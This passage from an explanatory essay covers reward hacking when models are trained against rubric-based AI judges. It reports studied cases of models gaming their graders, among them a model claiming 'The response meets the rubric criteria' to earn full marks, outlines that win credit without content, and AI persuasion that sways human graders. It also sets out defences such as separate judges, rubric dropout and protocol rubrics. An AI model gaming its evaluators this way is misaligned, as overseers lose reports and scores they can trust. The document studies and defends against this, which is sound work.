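That result should worry anyone who relies on human graders, but participants in both experiments were stating their own opinions. Nobody asked them to find errors or paid them for catching any, so the experiments don't show that AI can mislead an expert grader. The 2026 experiments provide a little evidence about whether knowledge makes a difference. AI's advantage over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. Housing experts know far more about evictions than either group did about its issue, so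 extrapolating to them would be risky.

In the 2025 experiments, a conversation with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Graders who only read a proposal should therefore be less easily swayed than graders who discuss it with the model that wrote it. Graders who have questions can send them in writing and share the answers with the whole panel.

### Using a separate judge and knowing when to stop

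The easiest precaution is to check a model's scores with a judge it wasn't trained against. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this every 20 steps while training a small model on medical rubrics. The training judge's score kept rising, to 72%, while a stronger judge's score for the same answers peaked at 31% around step 240 and then fell.

The second judge should come from a different model family than the training judge. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a judge from the same family also detected that answers had got worse, but it measured a smaller loss. The jury studies showed that even judges from different companies share many errors. If developers try many models and release whichever the second judge scores highest, they also select for models that exploit that judge's weaknesses.

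The stronger judge also reduces the problem when it is used for the training itself. In experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, this cut the decline in overall quality, as rated by judges without a rubric, from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. But the stronger judge that Yang and colleagues used cost at least 20 times as much per word as their training judge, so they used it only for occasional checks.

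Rubric dropout is a change to the training that requires fewer resources. At each step, the developers leave out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria when they calculate the reward, so a trick that satisfies one criterion doesn't raise the reward every time. This raised the stronger judge's score, averaged over the last third of training, by up to 3 points on medical questions and 7 on science questions. It made no difference in one of the smallest model's runs.

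Dropout slows the decline without stopping it. In the science run with the largest gain, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout and 21.5 without. The ordinary run had peaked at 67.5, well above the 57.4 that the dropout run averaged late in training, so stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have worked better than continuing with dropout. (The dropout run's own peak was slightly higher, at 69.8.)

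Stopping at the right time requires recognising the peak. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that doesn't require an outside judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric, then measured how much less likely it would have been to write them without it. In every run, this gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. A city that buys a finished model can't use either method, but it can ask the developer what they did.

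### Rubrics that set a procedure

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes reward hacking mainly to rubrics that add up separate criteria, because a model that misses the one decision that matters can make up the points on easy, less important criteria. In one example, an answer about an emergency doesn't advise calling 911 until after 2,165 characters.

The researchers tested this incentive before training the model, by editing its answers to 300 medical cases and recording how the reward changed. The second column shows results with the original criteria in groups, where a group counts only if the answer meets every criterion in it. The third shows results with "protocol" rubrics, where each group becomes a stage of the doctor's procedure and loses its points after a serious failure, such as delaying urgent care.

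| Edit to the answer | Criteria added up | Criteria grouped | Protocol rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved the rewards by about one point, so the smallest changes in the table mean little. With the ordinary sum, mentioning an extra item raises the reward substantially, and deleting the most important advice barely lowers it. The protocol rubric clearly penalises the needless test, but it still takes off only 2.2 points for deleting the key recommendation, the same amount it adds for naming an item without analysing it.

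Training on the ordinary sum cut the model's score on HealthBench's consensus criteria, which the researchers had kept out of training, from 54.1 to 26.0. With protocol rubrics, the score ended at 36.8, which recovers about two-fifths of the loss but is still far below the score before training. The model did improve on HealthBench's case-specific criteria, from 26.6 to 35.0.

Most of the benefit seems to come from not adding up separate marks. Grouping the original criteria gave 34.9, and having the judge read the whole list and give one overall score gave 36.7, almost as good as the protocol rubrics. But in science, rewriting the criteria as stages helped considerably more than either. Making answers 42% shorter left the score at 27.1, so length alone wasn't the cause.

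The researchers got the best medical result by training the model only to imitate example answers released with the rubrics, without optimising the score. This model scored 66.3 on the consensus criteria and did about as well as the protocol version on the case-specific ones. Imitation hurt performance elsewhere. For example, a larger version of the model dropped 12 points on a science exam.

Grouping criteria can also remove useful distinctions. If the city grouped the three positive criteria in its eviction rubric, both A (rent grants) and B (free lawyers) would get no points for them, because each proposal fails one. A better group might require a proposal to name the tenants, state when help reaches them, and show that it arrives before the hearing. Whoever writes the group has to know that timing matters, but a proposal could no longer make up for late payments by describing its target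 group well.

### Ignoring claims of correctness and attacking the rubric

Some models learn to praise their own work in the answers they give the judge. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trained model that was asked for a physics derivation. It responded by describing the derivation it had supposedly given, and added that "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave this response full marks, but gave 0.648 to another model's response that contained actual formulas.

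Wang and colleagues searched both models' science answers for such language and found it in 75.2% of the first model's and 1.7% of the second's. They then told the same judge to regrade those answers and give no credit for claims of correctness alone. The two models had originally received similar average scores, but the first model's fell from 0.830 to 0.404, while the second's barely changed, from 0.894 to 0.889.

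The instruction corrects the score but doesn't improve the answers, and it works only against a trick that somebody has already noticed. In a separate run, the first training method produced outlines that earned credit without the required content. For the final comparison, Wang and colleagues had another judge quote the passage that met each content criterion, and checked that the quotation was in the answer. The city could require the same of its judge models. A judge that must quote the sentence giving the payment date can't infer the date from the word "emergency", although the quoted date could still be false.

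Evaluators can also look for tricks before they use a rubric, as Roy and colleagues did. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model writes a bad answer that meets every criterion, a second confirms that it is seriously flawed, and a third revises the rubric to catch the flaw. After up to seven rounds, the rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics a model wrote in one attempt.

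This is a modest gain, and the tests were mostly in areas such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge, where a model can often detect a bad answer. For evictions, the second model would have to identify remedies that won't work, which is what the city is trying to do. The attack is still worth trying because it takes little effort.

### Blinded summaries and opposing critiques

None of these studies tested two defences that a city might well try first. One is the blinding described earlier, in which an editor cuts every proposal to a short summary in a standard format. The formula above gives an idea of the possible gain. If the summaries halved the standard deviation of persuasiveness from 2 to 1, the expected effectiveness of the winner of 100 proposals would rise from 1.1 to 1.8 in the independent case, and from −0.3 to 1.1 with the correlation of −0.6.

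That summaries would halve it is a guess. The closest measurement comes from the 2026 persuasion experiments, where Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI's replies about as short and as slow as the debaters'. Its checkable claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and its effect on opinions fell by 4.2 points from about 14. This eliminated its advantage over the debaters but left most of its persuasive power. The experiment changed length and speed together, so we can't tell from it what a length limit alone would do. A summary can also repeat a false claim or leave out the detail that makes a remedy work.

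The other defence is to give graders a critique of each proposal, written by a person or model whose task is to find reasons it would fail. A critic might point out the eight-week payment delay, but a critique can also be persuasive and wrong.

*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) shows how this could affect judge models, though the models it tested were diagnosing patients, not grading. The researchers gave 21 configurations of eight models a doctor's reasoning about 61 published cases. When the reasoning included the right diagnosis, the models listed that diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often than without it, partly because they could copy it. When the reasoning was misleading, they listed the right diagnosis 5.4 points less often on average. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while the rates for some newer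 models hardly changed.

The city should therefore get critiques of both A and B, and have graders record a grade for each proposal before and after reading them. It should also ask critics for objections that someone can check. An objection like "The grant office takes eight weeks to pay" is more useful than a page of general doubts, because an official can look up the payment records before anyone changes a grade.
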